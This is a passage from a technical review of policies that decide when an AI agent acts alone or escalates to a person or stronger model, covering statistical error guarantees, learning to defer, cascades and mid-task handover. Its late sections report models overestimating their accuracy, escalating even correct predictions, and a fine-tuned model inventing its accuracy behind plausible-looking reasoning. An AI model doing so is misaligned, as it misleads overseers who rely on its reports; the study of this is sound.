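Fixed-sequence testing needs no correction because of this stopping rule. The procedure can approve a threshold that breaks the limit only if it approves the first such threshold in the sequence, which has a probability of at most $\delta$. Under a 15% limit, the refund shop would approve the thresholds for 300 and 600 cases (bounds of 11.1% and 14.4%) and stop at the one for 800. It would keep the 600 cases that it would lose under the Bonferroni correction.

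The team has to fix the order in which it tests the thresholds before it looks at the labels. The first threshold also has to accept enough cases. A very strict one may accept only five, and even if all five answers are right, that is too few to show that the error rate is below 20%, so the procedure would stop immediately.

Recent work on language models doesn't always correct for testing several thresholds. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) accepts a threshold only if every stricter one also passes, as in fixed-sequence testing. *I-CALM* (2026), which chooses thresholds for GPT-5 mini's answers to factual questions, uses the Bonferroni correction. *Symmetry-Aware Likelihood-Orbit Aggregation for Selective Left-Right Claim Verification* (2026) scans many thresholds with uncorrected bounds, so it claims no guarantee for the one it selects. A method without a correction can accept more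 cases, so it helps to check for one before comparing coverage between papers.

A team can also choose the threshold on one sample and compute the bound on another. It can then try any number of thresholds on the first sample, because it tests only one on the second. Snowflake's *Measure, Don't Guess* is an example, though it is a vendor's test of its own decision model. The model sorted consumers' complaints about financial companies into seven categories. On 300 complaints, Snowflake tried every distinct score as a threshold and chose the one that accepted the most complaints, with at least 100 accepted and at most 5% errors. This threshold, about 0.906, accepted 131 complaints, six of them wrongly sorted.

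Six errors in 131 is 4.6%, but the Clopper–Pearson upper bound is about 8.8% even without a correction, so those 300 complaints could not establish that the error rate was within the 5% limit. Of 3,000 other complaints, 1,524 passed the same cutoff. They included 55 errors, a rate of 3.6% with an upper bound of 4.5%. At a conventional cutoff of 0.80, 2,340 complaints would have passed, with an error rate of 6.8%. The labels were the recorded categories, which Snowflake did not check independently.

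The shop may want to fit its calibrator on the same cases that it uses to set the threshold. Shen points out that this is safe for Platt scaling with a positive slope, because the possible sets of accepted cases depend only on the order of the stated confidences, which the labels don't affect. The same argument doesn't cover isotonic regression, which uses the labels to decide which levels to merge.

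### How many cases a guarantee takes

If a sample contains no errors, the calculation is short. With a true error rate of $\alpha$, the chance of $n$ right answers in a row is $(1-\alpha)^n$. To certify an error rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence, this chance has to be at most 5% when $\alpha$ is 0.01:

$$0.99^{n} \leq 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad n \geq 299.$$

The next table shows how many accepted cases a team needs at 95% confidence for a single threshold chosen in advance.

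| Error limit | With no errors | With one error | With two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The 299 cases must all be accepted cases, so a threshold that accepts 30% of cases needs about 1,000 labelled cases. The agent's error rate also has to be well below the limit for it to pass reliably. An agent with a 0.5% error rate has a 22% chance of making no mistakes in 299 cases.

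With the data it has, the shop can't guarantee a 10% error limit for the refund agent at any threshold. The agent's error rate at a confidence of 0.99 is 8%, but the upper bound from 300 cases is 11.1%. If the rate stayed at 8%, the shop would need about 650 cases at that level, or roughly 2,200 labelled cases in total.

Shen had the same difficulty in experiments with small open models. Each of the 22 combinations of model and benchmark had 200 calibration questions, to which Shen applied a corrected Clopper–Pearson bound with 95% confidence. With an error limit of 20%, only three combinations received a threshold.

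| Model and questions | Coverage on test questions | Error rate among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, science | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, science | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, common misconceptions | 43.6% | 14.2% |

With a 10% limit, none of the 22 did. The largest Qwen model was wrong on 8.2% of the science questions in the test, but a similar error rate, 16 errors in 200 questions, would give an upper bound of 11.9% even before the correction.

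A refusal therefore doesn't show that a model is unsafe. The largest Gemma model was right on 89.2% of the science test questions, slightly more than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, but received no threshold at the 20% limit. It probably happened to make more mistakes on its 200 calibration questions. Shen regards refusal as the correct default where errors are serious, since it returns the decision to a person. This is reasonable, but a team that gets a refusal should find out whether it needs a better agent or just more labels.

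### A test on language model judges

In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) tested how often such guarantees hold in practice. They used language models to judge which of two texts people would prefer. Each case went first to Mistral-7B, then to GPT-3.5 if Mistral's confidence was below its threshold, and then to GPT-4 if GPT-3.5's was too. If GPT-4's confidence was also below its threshold, the system gave no verdict. They set each model's threshold by fixed-sequence testing with an exact binomial bound, using 500 calibration cases and a $\delta$ of 0.1.

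They repeated the experiment with 1,000 random splits of the data and counted how often agreement with people reached the target. If the guarantee holds, at least 90% of the splits should reach it. The table compares the method with two simpler rules that used GPT-4 alone.

| Rule | Summaries, target 90%: coverage | Success | Chat answers, target 85%: coverage | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold equal to the target | 89.6% | 42.0% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
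| Lowest threshold with observed errors within the limit | 57.7% | 47.5% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Three models with an exact bound | 55.7% | 90.8% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

Setting the threshold equal to the target treats the scores as calibrated, and this almost never worked on the chat answers. The rule based on observed errors succeeded about half the time, as expected of a rule that goes as close to the limit as the sample allows. The exact bound succeeded slightly more than 90% of the time, with similar coverage. The rows aren't perfectly comparable, because the last one also uses three models instead of one.

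To get a better confidence score, Jung and colleagues showed each model example judgements from five people, one person at a time, and averaged the five resulting probabilities. On the summaries, GPT-4's averaged score had an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.55 for its stated confidence. The guarantee doesn't depend on how well the score ranks cases, but with a score close to chance, the thresholds would have accepted far fewer of them. The models are now old, but the statistics don't depend on which model supplies the scores.

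### Guarantees on average over samples

The guarantees so far apply to the particular threshold a team computes from its own sample, with a small chance $\delta$ of failure. Conformal risk control gives a weaker guarantee. It builds on conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed from the late 1990s to produce sets of answers that contain the right one with a chosen probability. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends conformal prediction to other losses, provided that making the rule stricter never increases the loss.

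The share of all cases on which the agent acts wrongly meets this condition, because raising the threshold can only remove wrong actions. The method picks the lowest threshold for which

$$\frac{\text{errors} + 1}{n + 1} \leq \alpha.$$

With a 10% limit, the refund shop can accept 600 cases, since 73/1,001 is 7.3%. Accepting 800 would give 129/1,001, or 12.9%. The correction amounts to one extra error, far less than Clopper–Pearson adds.

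It can be so small because the limit holds only on average. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that this average is over both the calibration data and the new case. In a test on medical images with a limit of 10%, the average loss over 1,000 random splits was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results followed a bell curve, about 45% of the splits exceeded the limit, though some of the spread comes from the test images. Anyone who calibrates once gets one result from this distribution and can't tell whether it is over the limit.

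Selective risk doesn't meet the condition, because a stricter threshold can make it worse. The earlier agent was right more often at a score of 0.82 than at 0.88, so raising the threshold from 0.82 to 0.88 increases its selective risk from 15% to 22%. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that their method can fail by an arbitrary amount for losses that don't meet the condition.

*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes a standard fix for non-monotone losses, which replaces each case's loss with the worst loss it would have at any stricter threshold. For selective risk, this rules out every threshold. The usual loss gives credit for each right answer the agent accepts, but a stricter threshold would reject that answer, so the worst-case loss gives no credit for it.

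Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, instead studies the rule most teams would try first, the lowest threshold whose observed selective risk is within the limit. The rule nearly keeps the limit on average if removing one case from the sample barely moves the threshold. Let $K$ be the largest number of places in the ranking that the threshold moves when any one case is removed. The allowance is then

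$$\frac{2\max\{\alpha,\, 1-\alpha\}\,\mathbb{E}[K]}{n+1}.$$

With 1,000 cases, a limit of 20% and an average $K$ of 5, this allowance is 0.8 percentage points. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* that converting such an allowance into an error rate requires dividing it by coverage, which Angelopoulos's stated result does not do. At 10% coverage, the allowance would be 8 points.

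Wang, Ye and colleagues also construct an example in which a closely related rule's error rate exceeds the limit even on average. Their own method starts from a threshold with a known safety margin and loosens it by a limited number of cases. If the refund shop knew that its 800-case threshold had a true error rate of 16%, it could consider at most 38 more cases under a 20% limit. The shop would first have to establish the margin on separate data. For a shop with a single sample and a few possible thresholds, Clopper–Pearson is simpler and gives a stronger guarantee.

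### A bound for similar cases

A more serious objection is that all these guarantees cover the accepted cases only as a group. A low average error rate that comes mostly from damaged parcels does little for a customer whose parcel is lost. In the earlier example, the agent's answers at 0.95 were wrong in 26% of lost-parcel cases, even though the threshold that accepts them has a certified error rate below 15%.

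Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds*, try to bound the chance of being right for each kind of case. Three language models debate a multiple-choice question for up to four rounds. After each round, the system records the average probability of the leading answer and its lead over the second. It then looks up the 128, 256 and 512 most similar calibration cases and computes a lower bound from each group:

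$$\text{lower bound} = \text{share right} - \text{allowance for differences} - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(12/\delta)}{2k}}.$$

Here $k$ is the number of similar cases, and the 12 comes from four rounds and three group sizes. The system acts as soon as the highest of the three bounds reaches $1-\alpha$, and if that hasn't happened by the fourth round, it sends the question to a person. The user sets a budget $\beta$ for wrong actions as a share of all questions, which the method divides into three parts:

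$$\beta = \delta + \alpha + \varepsilon.$$

The first part, $\delta$, accounts for the chance that the calibration sample is unrepresentative. The second, $\alpha$, is the error rate the threshold permits, and $\varepsilon$ accounts for information lost by summarizing a debate in two numbers. The experiments fixed $\delta$ at 0.03 and $\varepsilon$ at 0.02.

The table shows results on six benchmarks, averaged over ten random splits. The second column gives the error rate the system would have had if it had acted on every final-round answer.

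| Benchmark | Final-round error rate | Budget | Share acted on | Accuracy when acting | Wrong actions, share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 8% | 33% | 84.4% | 96.4% | 3.0% |
| ARC-Challenge | 5% | 22% | 75.5% | 97.1% | 2.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | 16% | 38% | 71.1% | 93.9% | 4.4% |
| LogiQA | 24% | 31% | 27.9% | 88.9% | 3.2% |
| GPQA | 28% | 77% | 53.3% | 82.5% | 9.4% |
| MuSR | 34% | 76% | 9.0% | 70.3% | 2.7% |

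Wang, Xie and colleagues emphasize that the method used only 9% to 12% of its budget on the first four benchmarks. This is much less impressive than it sounds, because every budget is larger than the final-round error rate, so even a system that acted on everything would have stayed within budget. The researchers also used training data to choose each budget so that wrong actions would use at most 10% of it, which mostly explains the low usage. They describe the budgets for GPQA and MuSR as a sign of insufficient data, not as safe settings.

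The budgets are large because the last term of the formula would keep the statistical lower bound at or below about 0.92 even if all 512 similar cases were right. With these settings, the system can't act at all on a budget below roughly 13%.

Plain thresholds did about as well when the researchers tuned them to act on the same share of questions. Accuracy differed by at most 1.6 percentage points on the first four benchmarks. Wang, Xie and colleagues concede this in their ICML 2026 abstract and present their method's advantage as procedural, since a user can declare a budget and get a rule before deployment. The guarantee holds only if the allowances for differences between cases and for lost information are large enough. The researchers' checks can show that an allowance is too small but can't prove that it is large enough.

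A simpler answer to the objection is to certify a separate threshold for each important group. The shop could set one for lost parcels and another for damaged ones, dividing $\delta$ between them. This needs no assumption about which cases are similar, but each group needs its own few hundred labelled cases.

### Cases unlike the calibration set

The guarantees also assume that new cases resemble the calibration set. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation by calibrating on answers from one group of chat models and testing on answers from others. The thresholds still met the target in more than 90% of the splits, with slightly lower coverage. This is encouraging for cases where the chat model changes, but Shen's thresholds failed when reused on a different benchmark.

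Snowflake tested the cutoff on more recent complaints than those used to choose it. The share about credit reporting had risen from 33% in the earliest sample to 61%, but the cutoff still met the 5% limit. The 4.5% bound comes from the later complaints, so it doesn't depend on the two periods being alike. It does assume that future complaints will resemble those from 2022 to 2024.

*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) replaces the one-off certificate with an upper bound on selective risk that stays valid however often a team checks it. The bound is an upper bound on wrong actions divided by a lower bound on coverage, both calculated from a recent window of cases. To use it, the refund shop would have to keep labelling some of the refunds the agent decides alone.

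## Deferral policies other than a single fixed threshold

A threshold on the agent's score ignores whether the person who receives the case will do better, and it usually applies only after the agent has finished. Learning to defer and model cascades address the first limitation, and escalation during the task addresses the second. A team can also let the agent itself decide whether to escalate. Each of these policies can outperform a fixed threshold, but most need data that a threshold doesn't.

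### Learning to defer

Under the earlier cost rule for fallible reviewers, the agent acts when its chance of being right is at least $q - r/L$, where $q$ is the reviewer's accuracy, $r$ the cost of a review and $L$ the cost of a mistake. That rule uses one value of $q$ for every case, whereas learning-to-defer methods estimate the reviewer's accuracy for each case.

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) uses a medical example to introduce the idea that deferral should depend on the human's accuracy as well as the model's confidence. A model that detects melanoma may be unreliable on non-pigmented melanoma, so a fixed confidence threshold would send those patients to a doctor. But if the doctor is even less accurate on them, the model should decide despite its low confidence.

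The refund shop could have the same problem. Suppose a review costs $10, a mistake costs $50, and staff are right 95% of the time overall, which gives a threshold of 0.75. Staff do badly on messages in Polish, which they read through a translation tool, but they are always right about parcels marked as delivered, because they can phone the courier. The table shows 100 cases of each type.

| Type of case | Agent right | Staff right | Choice at threshold 0.75 | Cheaper choice |
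|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages in Polish | 70% | 60% | Staff, $3,000 | Agent, $1,500 |
| Parcels marked as delivered | 78% | 100% | Agent, $1,100 | Staff, $1,000 |
| Both | | | $4,100 | $2,500 |

Under the threshold, staff get the cases they are worst at, and the agent keeps the ones staff would always get right. Letting the agent decide all 200 cases would cost $2,600 and sending them all to staff would cost $4,000, so the threshold is worse here than no policy. With a separate $q$ for each type, the rule gives thresholds of 0.40 for Polish messages and 0.80 for delivered parcels, which lead to the cheaper choice in both rows.

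Madras and colleagues prove that learning to defer is equivalent to ordinary rejection with a fixed penalty if the human's expected loss is the same on every case. The extra work is therefore worthwhile only if reviewers' accuracy varies and the team can predict how it varies from case to case.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derive the best rule when asking the expert is free, which is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model. One way to apply it is to estimate the two chances separately and compare them. Their own method trains the model and the deferral rule together, by treating "defer" as an extra label. If $o_y$ is the output for the correct label and $o_{\text{defer}}$ the output for deferring, the loss on each training case is

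$$-\ln o_y - \mathbb{1}[\text{expert right}]\,\ln o_{\text{defer}}.$$

The second term counts only when the expert was right, so training raises the "defer" output on the kinds of cases the expert handles well. Suppose the best label has a 70% chance of being correct and the expert has a 90% chance. An ideally trained network outputs 0.7/1.9 = 0.37 for the label and 0.9/1.9 = 0.47 for "defer", so it defers. The outputs rank the two options correctly, but neither is the probability of being right, so a team has to convert them before showing them to anyone or comparing them with a cost-based threshold.

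Joint training helps when the model isn't flexible enough to fit every case. Mozannar and Sontag describe a population with two groups, in which the expert is perfect on the larger group and the model can separate the classes only with a straight line. A model trained alone is fitted to both groups and probably separates the classes in neither, whereas joint training lets it leave the larger group to the expert and fit the smaller one well. A shop that uses a vendor's agent can't retrain it this way, but it can still estimate how accurate its staff are on each type of case.

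Either approach needs cases that record the input, the correct answer and the expert's decision. The refund shop doesn't have these yet. Its staff supplied the correct answers for the 1,000 cases, so measuring staff accuracy against those answers would make staff appear to be right every time. The shop would need a more careful check, perhaps by two senior colleagues, of a random sample of ordinary staff decisions. That sample should include cases the agent now handles alone, because otherwise the shop won't know how well staff would do on them.

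Madras and colleagues suggest pooling decisions from many people, since human errors often follow common patterns. They tested their method on simulated decision-makers because real decision data was hard to get, and Mozannar and Sontag also relied partly on synthetic experts. The size of the benefit with real reviewers is therefore less certain than the theory.

### Cascades of models

In a cascade, a cheap model answers first and passes hard cases to a stronger, more expensive one. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, prove that the best rule passes on a case when

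$$p_2 - p_1 > c,$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the chances that the first and second model are right and $c$ is the cost of the second model as a fraction of the cost of a mistake. A confidence threshold looks only at $p_1$. It does equally well if ranking the cases by $p_1$ gives the same order as ranking them by $p_1 - p_2$.

This condition holds if the large model is equally accurate on every case, but it can also hold when hard cases are harder for both models. Suppose the small model is right on 20% of hard cases and 80% of easy ones, and the large model on 60% and 90%. Escalating a hard case gains 40 percentage points and escalating an easy one gains 10, so low confidence still marks the cases where the large model helps most. If the large model were also right on only 20% of hard cases, a confidence threshold would use the budget on hard cases, where escalation gains nothing.

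Jitkrittum and colleagues demonstrated three such failures on image classifiers. When the second model was a specialist in dog breeds, a confidence threshold wasted calls by sending it pictures of other things. When some categories had random labels, the threshold sent those images on even though the second model predicted them no better. The threshold also did worse when categories that were rare in the training data became common in the test data, because it didn't account for the larger network being more accurate on them. With two generalist models and clean, balanced data, the threshold was hard to improve on.

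Running the second model on every case to learn $p_2$ would defeat the purpose of a cascade. The researchers therefore trained a small network on held-out images to predict, from the first model's probabilities alone, the benefit of passing a case on. This network beat the confidence threshold in all three situations, but training it requires labelled cases that both models have answered. When the dog specialist had also seen 8% of the other training images, its strengths were harder to predict, and one version of the network overfit.

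The small network learned to give up on images where the first model's confidence was extremely low. An agent that gives a single confidence score could apply the same idea with two thresholds. The shop would act on high-scoring answers, send those in the middle range to a stronger model and send the lowest-scoring ones directly to staff. This makes sense only if labelled cases show that the stronger model rarely corrects the lowest-scoring answers.

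Jitkrittum and colleagues didn't test language models in their experiments, but cascades of language models are common, and *Knowing When to Ask for Help* describes several. FrugalGPT (2023) tries models in order of price and stops when a learned scorer accepts the answer. Two systems from 2025 escalate when cheap models disagree. Shaikh writes that cascades and routers can cut computing costs by large factors without lowering quality. However, agreement is a poor guide to correctness when models make the same mistakes, as the three models in the study by Kaddour and colleagues did before starting their programming tasks.

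Tasks that every model fails also limit what a cascade can achieve. In Shaikh's own test, the small and the large coding model both failed on 43 of 257 tasks, so even a cascade that always chose the right model would solve only 214, or 83.3%. That is just six more than the large model solves alone, so the cascade's main advantage is its lower cost.

### Escalation during the task

A threshold on the finished answer can't save the compute used to produce it. Shaikh's policy lets a small model hand over to a stronger one partway through, based on a running estimate of the small model's chance of success. The debating models in *Budgeted Act-or-Defer* could also stop early, but to act rather than to defer.

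The estimate, which Shaikh calls a belief, starts at the model's overall success rate $\pi$. Each step produces a signal $e_s$, such as how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next words. Labelled runs show how common each signal is in runs that succeed, $f_1$, and in runs that fail, $f_0$. After $t$ steps, the belief $B_t$ is given by

$$\ln\frac{B_t}{1-B_t} = \ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} + \sum_{s=1}^{t}\ln\frac{f_1(e_s)}{f_0(e_s)}.$$

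The refund agent is right 78% of the time, so its odds of success start at 3.55 to 1. If an order lookup returns an error, which happens in 10% of successful runs and 40% of failed ones, the odds fall to a quarter of that, and the belief that the run will succeed drops to 0.47. If the agent then finds a matching policy clause, which happens in 60% of successful runs and 30% of failed ones, the odds double and the belief rises to 0.64.

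A signal that is equally common in successful and failed runs leaves the belief unchanged. In the programming study, Claude Opus 4.5's estimates fell in nearly every run, by similar amounts whether or not the run succeeded, so the fall would barely change the belief in a properly fitted update. The formula also assumes that signals are independent given the outcome, so it counts the same evidence twice if two lookups fail because of the same outage. Shaikh therefore recommends correcting the belief against actual outcomes, for example with isotonic regression at each step.

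#### A threshold that changes over time

If the only choices are to hand over now or finish the task alone, the model should hand over when its belief is below

$$\tau_t = q - \frac{\gamma}{L} + \frac{(T-t)\kappa}{L}.$$

Here $q$ is the stronger model's accuracy, $\gamma$ is the cost of handing over, $T$ is the total number of steps, and $\kappa$ is the cost of each step. The first two terms are the cost rule for fallible reviewers, and the last term is the cost of the remaining steps. The threshold is therefore highest at the start, when finishing the task alone would cost the most.

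The model can also take one more step and then decide with better evidence. To account for this, Shaikh works backwards from the last step. At each earlier step, the method compares the loss from handing over with the loss from taking one more step plus the expected loss from the best decision afterwards. This still gives a threshold at every step, but the threshold needn't rise or fall steadily.

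Shaikh compared the policies on 40,000 simulated tasks of 40 steps each. The small model was right 60% of the time and the stronger one 90%. The penalty was 1 for a mistake, 0.15 for a handover and 0.002 for a step. The last column is the sum of the penalties for mistakes and computing.

| Policy | Accuracy | Steps and handovers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 60.1% | 0.080 | 0.479 |
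| Stronger model alone | 90.1% | 0.150 | 0.249 |
| Threshold after the task is finished | 95.9% | 0.140 | 0.181 |
| Changing threshold that ignores the option to wait | 93.4% | 0.129 | 0.195 |
| Constant threshold, checked at every step | 95.8% | 0.111 | 0.153 |
| Optimal changing threshold | 96.0% | 0.111 | 0.151 |

Most of the saving comes from checking the belief during the task. Letting the threshold vary over time added almost nothing over a tuned constant threshold. The simple formula did worse because its first threshold, 0.83, is above the starting belief of 0.60, so it handed over 62% of the tasks after one step. Because the penalty per step was small and waiting brought useful evidence, the optimal threshold stayed between 0.02 and 0.08 until the last step, when it jumped to 0.75. With a penalty ten times as large, the optimal threshold was close to 1 for the first 20 steps, fell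 to about 0.20 near step 37 and then rose again.

The simulation assumes that the stronger model is equally accurate on easy and hard tasks. This is why some policies are more accurate than the stronger model alone, and Shaikh warns against giving that result any weight.

In another simulation, Shaikh gave some failing tasks the signals of successful ones. When 30% of the failures looked confident in this way, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The share of tasks handed over also fell, from 47% to 37%, even though more of them needed help.

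#### A test on two coding models

Shaikh also tried the policy on the 257 programming tasks, with Qwen2.5-Coder models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. A logistic regression computed the belief from running averages of three signals derived from token probabilities. The regression's AUROC rose from 0.51 at the start of an answer to 0.76 at the end, so stopping earlier means deciding on weaker evidence.

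With a constant threshold of 0.50, the small model handed over 37% of the tasks, on average after writing 29% of its answer. Together, the small model and the model it handed tasks to solved 74.7% of the tasks, compared with 62.3% for the small model alone. Handing over a random 37% would have given about 69%, so using the belief to choose which tasks to hand over solved roughly 14 more tasks. Escalating during the answer reached 75% accuracy with 30% fewer tokens than waiting until the answer was complete.

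Shaikh also reports that the pair generated slightly fewer tokens than the small model alone, but this counts tokens from both models equally. The larger model has nearly five times as many parameters, so its tokens normally cost more. The test also covered only one pair of models, one set of tasks and one run, with a constant threshold, and Shaikh acknowledges most of these limits. Nobody has yet shown on real models that the optimal changing threshold is worth the extra effort.

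This policy suits long runs in which failure shows early. It needs labelled runs with a signal from every step, and Shaikh's signals also require token probabilities while the model is still writing. The stronger model can't read the small model's internal state, so the handover has to consist of text, such as the reasoning so far and the results of any lookups. An agent that takes actions could issue a refund before it escalates, so the shop would have to check the belief before every step that it can't undo.

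### Letting the agent decide

A language model can also decide for itself whether to escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested this with eight models on four main tasks: predicting whether guests would cancel hotel bookings, whether a lender would approve loans, whether readers would call comments toxic, and which of two films a user would prefer. Content filters prevented GPT-5-mini from doing the film task.

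Each prompt included a hint about accuracy, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 had their loans approved. A straight line fitted to each model's escalation rates gave the accuracy at which that model would escalate half the time.

| Model | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
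| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Above 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Above 100% |

A model with a low threshold acts even when it is likely to be wrong, and one with a high threshold escalates predictions that are probably right. A threshold above 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even if its prediction were certain to be right. Neither model size nor family explained the differences in threshold. The thresholds are rough estimates because several models' escalation rates did not fall steadily as accuracy rose.

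The researchers then left out the hint and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from its escalation rate. These estimates averaged between 76% and 97%, while the models' true averages were between 75% and 80%. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini's inferred average of 80% was close to its actual 78%, but only because large errors cancelled out. Its errors ranged from 38 points too low on some loan applications to 27 points too high on some comments.

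A model's overconfidence did not predict its escalation threshold. Mixtral 8x7B was the most overconfident model, yet it escalated most of the time. A team therefore has to measure both, because a model that escalates often may still overestimate its accuracy.

#### Stating the costs

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju next told two models that a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating, which makes 75% the right threshold. They tested this with and without extra reasoning before the decision. The table shows how often each model's choices matched that threshold.

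| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs helped Qwen only when combined with reasoning. GPT-5-mini improved with either change alone and improved most with both. Even the best result had about one wrong decision in eight, although the prompt contained both numbers needed for the calculation. The reasoning runs used only 50 scenarios per condition, versus 250 for the others, so their figures are less precise.

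#### Fine-tuning

The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples. Each example showed how to take the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with 1. For instance, with an accuracy of 91% and a ratio of 4, the expected cost of acting is 0.09 × 4 = 0.36, which is below 1, so the model should act. After training on three of the tasks, the model scored between 98.3% and 100% on every task and wording, including 100% on the film task, which it had not trained on.

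Without the hint, its score fell to about 84% on the two tasks where the researchers tried this. The model still did the arithmetic correctly but made up the accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. This did little harm at extreme cost ratios. If a mistake costs 50 times as much as escalating, the threshold is 98%, so any made-up figure in that range leads to escalation. At a ratio of 4, where the exact accuracy matters, the score was only 48% to 68%.

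Fine-tuning therefore taught the model to apply the cost rule, but not to recognize when its predictions were likely to be wrong. A team with a reliable accuracy figure to put in the prompt can apply the rule without errors in one line of code, by comparing that figure with a threshold. Fine-tuning is more useful for agents that receive costs in words or have to weigh them in the middle of a longer task.

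### Telling the model the threshold

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) proposes a scoring rule that makes it worthwhile for a model to follow a stated threshold. The instructions tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above $t$. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points.

If the chance of being right is $p$, the expected score for answering is

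$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

Multiplying the expected score by $1-t$ gives $p(1-t) - (1-p)t = p - t$, so answering has a positive expected score exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 0.50, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.90. In an ordinary test with no penalty, $t$ is zero, so any guess with a nonzero chance of being right has a positive expected score.

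The rule agrees with the refund shop's costs. At the shop's threshold of 0.80, the penalty for a wrong answer is 4 points. Compared with escalating, a right answer saves the shop $10 by avoiding a review, while a wrong answer loses it $40, because it avoids the $10 review but causes a $50 mistake. The loss is four times the gain, so one point is worth $10.

In training or testing, the rule rewards a model for abstaining at the right point, but the model still needs a good estimate of $p$. An overconfident model will answer too often and lose points. Putting the threshold in a prompt may have little effect, since Qwen3.5-9B barely responded to stated costs when it answered without reasoning. A team that tries this should count how often the agent is right just above each stated threshold, as it would for any other confidence score.

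### Signals that a single score discards

One argument for more complex policies is that a single score doesn't show why a case is uncertain. A refund case might score 0.60 because a photo is missing, which requires a message to the customer, or because the refund policy doesn't cover the situation, which requires a manager.

Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on content moderation in *LLM Performance Predictors*. They asked language models whether posts broke a rule, and the models could answer "yes", "no", that the evidence was inconclusive, or that the rule's definition was unclear. They suggest sending cases with inconclusive evidence to senior reviewers and using cases with an unclear definition to improve the policy.

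They combined these answers with token probabilities and stated confidence in a regression that predicts whether the model's answer is right, then calibrated the regression's output with Platt scaling or isotonic regression. They still made the final decision by applying a threshold to one score, but that score was based on more information.

On a set of 1,680 English texts, the combined score had a higher AUROC than the best single token-probability measure for all seven models tested. The gain was largest for GPT-4o-mini, from 0.84 to 0.93, and negligible for GPT-4o. On 1,500 short videos in 12 languages, the combined score ranked answers better for only three of nine models. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the AUROC fell from 0.75 to 0.68. Each video test set contained only 45 wrong answers, so the smaller differences mean little, but adding signals clearly doesn't always improve the ranking.

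Bachar and colleagues overstate the savings. For GPT-4o-mini on the texts, they report a cost of $38, compared with $127 for accepting every answer. But their figures imply that a review costs about $0.54, so the 148 reviews alone would cost about $80. Their formula deducts the cost of mistakes that reviewers catch twice, first by leaving it out of the total and then by subtracting it as a saving. Deducting it once gives a total of about $123, only about $4 less than accepting every answer.

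The saving is small because a review costs 64% as much as a mistake in this study, so a review is worthwhile only when an answer is more likely to be wrong than right. The combined score still does better than the other measures at these costs. It found about 100 of the 150 wrong answers with 148 reviews, while the best single measure needed 331 reviews to find about as many. If reviews cost less or mistakes cost more, this difference would produce a large saving.

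Bachar and colleagues also found that asking the models to reason step by step made them more confident and less well calibrated, so they had the models answer directly. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that reasoning helped, but their models were applying costs to an accuracy they had been given. That result doesn't show that reasoning helps models estimate that accuracy.

A vote count can lose information about how agents disagree. *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) sorts moderation cases into four groups by whether agents reach the same conclusion and whether they give similar reasons. Two agents might both remove a comment, one because it is a threat and the other because it is spam. A vote would record full agreement. On the paper's test set, the four groups were a better guide to which posts divided human annotators than measures of how much the agents disagreed. The method has not yet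 been tried with human reviewers, and a post that divides annotators isn't necessarily one the agents got wrong.

### Changing costs and checking decisions

Shaikh argues for keeping the estimate of success separate from the decision rule, even when a model could learn the decision directly. Thresholds are then easy to recalculate when costs change, and people can check a logged estimate, such as "22% chance of being right", independently of the decision. From logged scores, the refund shop could work out which of last month's refunds a different threshold would have escalated, which it couldn't do from a log of the agent's own yes-or-no decisions.

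The fine-tuned model of DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju writes out its reasoning, but relying on that reasoning is dangerous. In the experiment without hints, a reader would have seen a correct calculation based on an accuracy figure the model had invented. The table compares the policies on these points.

| Policy | Extra data it needs | When it can beat a fixed threshold | If costs change |
|---|---|---|---|
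| Learning to defer | Reviewers' decisions on cases with independently checked answers | Reviewers are much better at some types of case than others | Recalculate if the estimates are separate; retrain if the costs were part of joint training |
| Cascade with a learned rule | Both models' answers to the same labelled cases | The stronger model has predictable weak areas | Change the minimum benefit $c$ |
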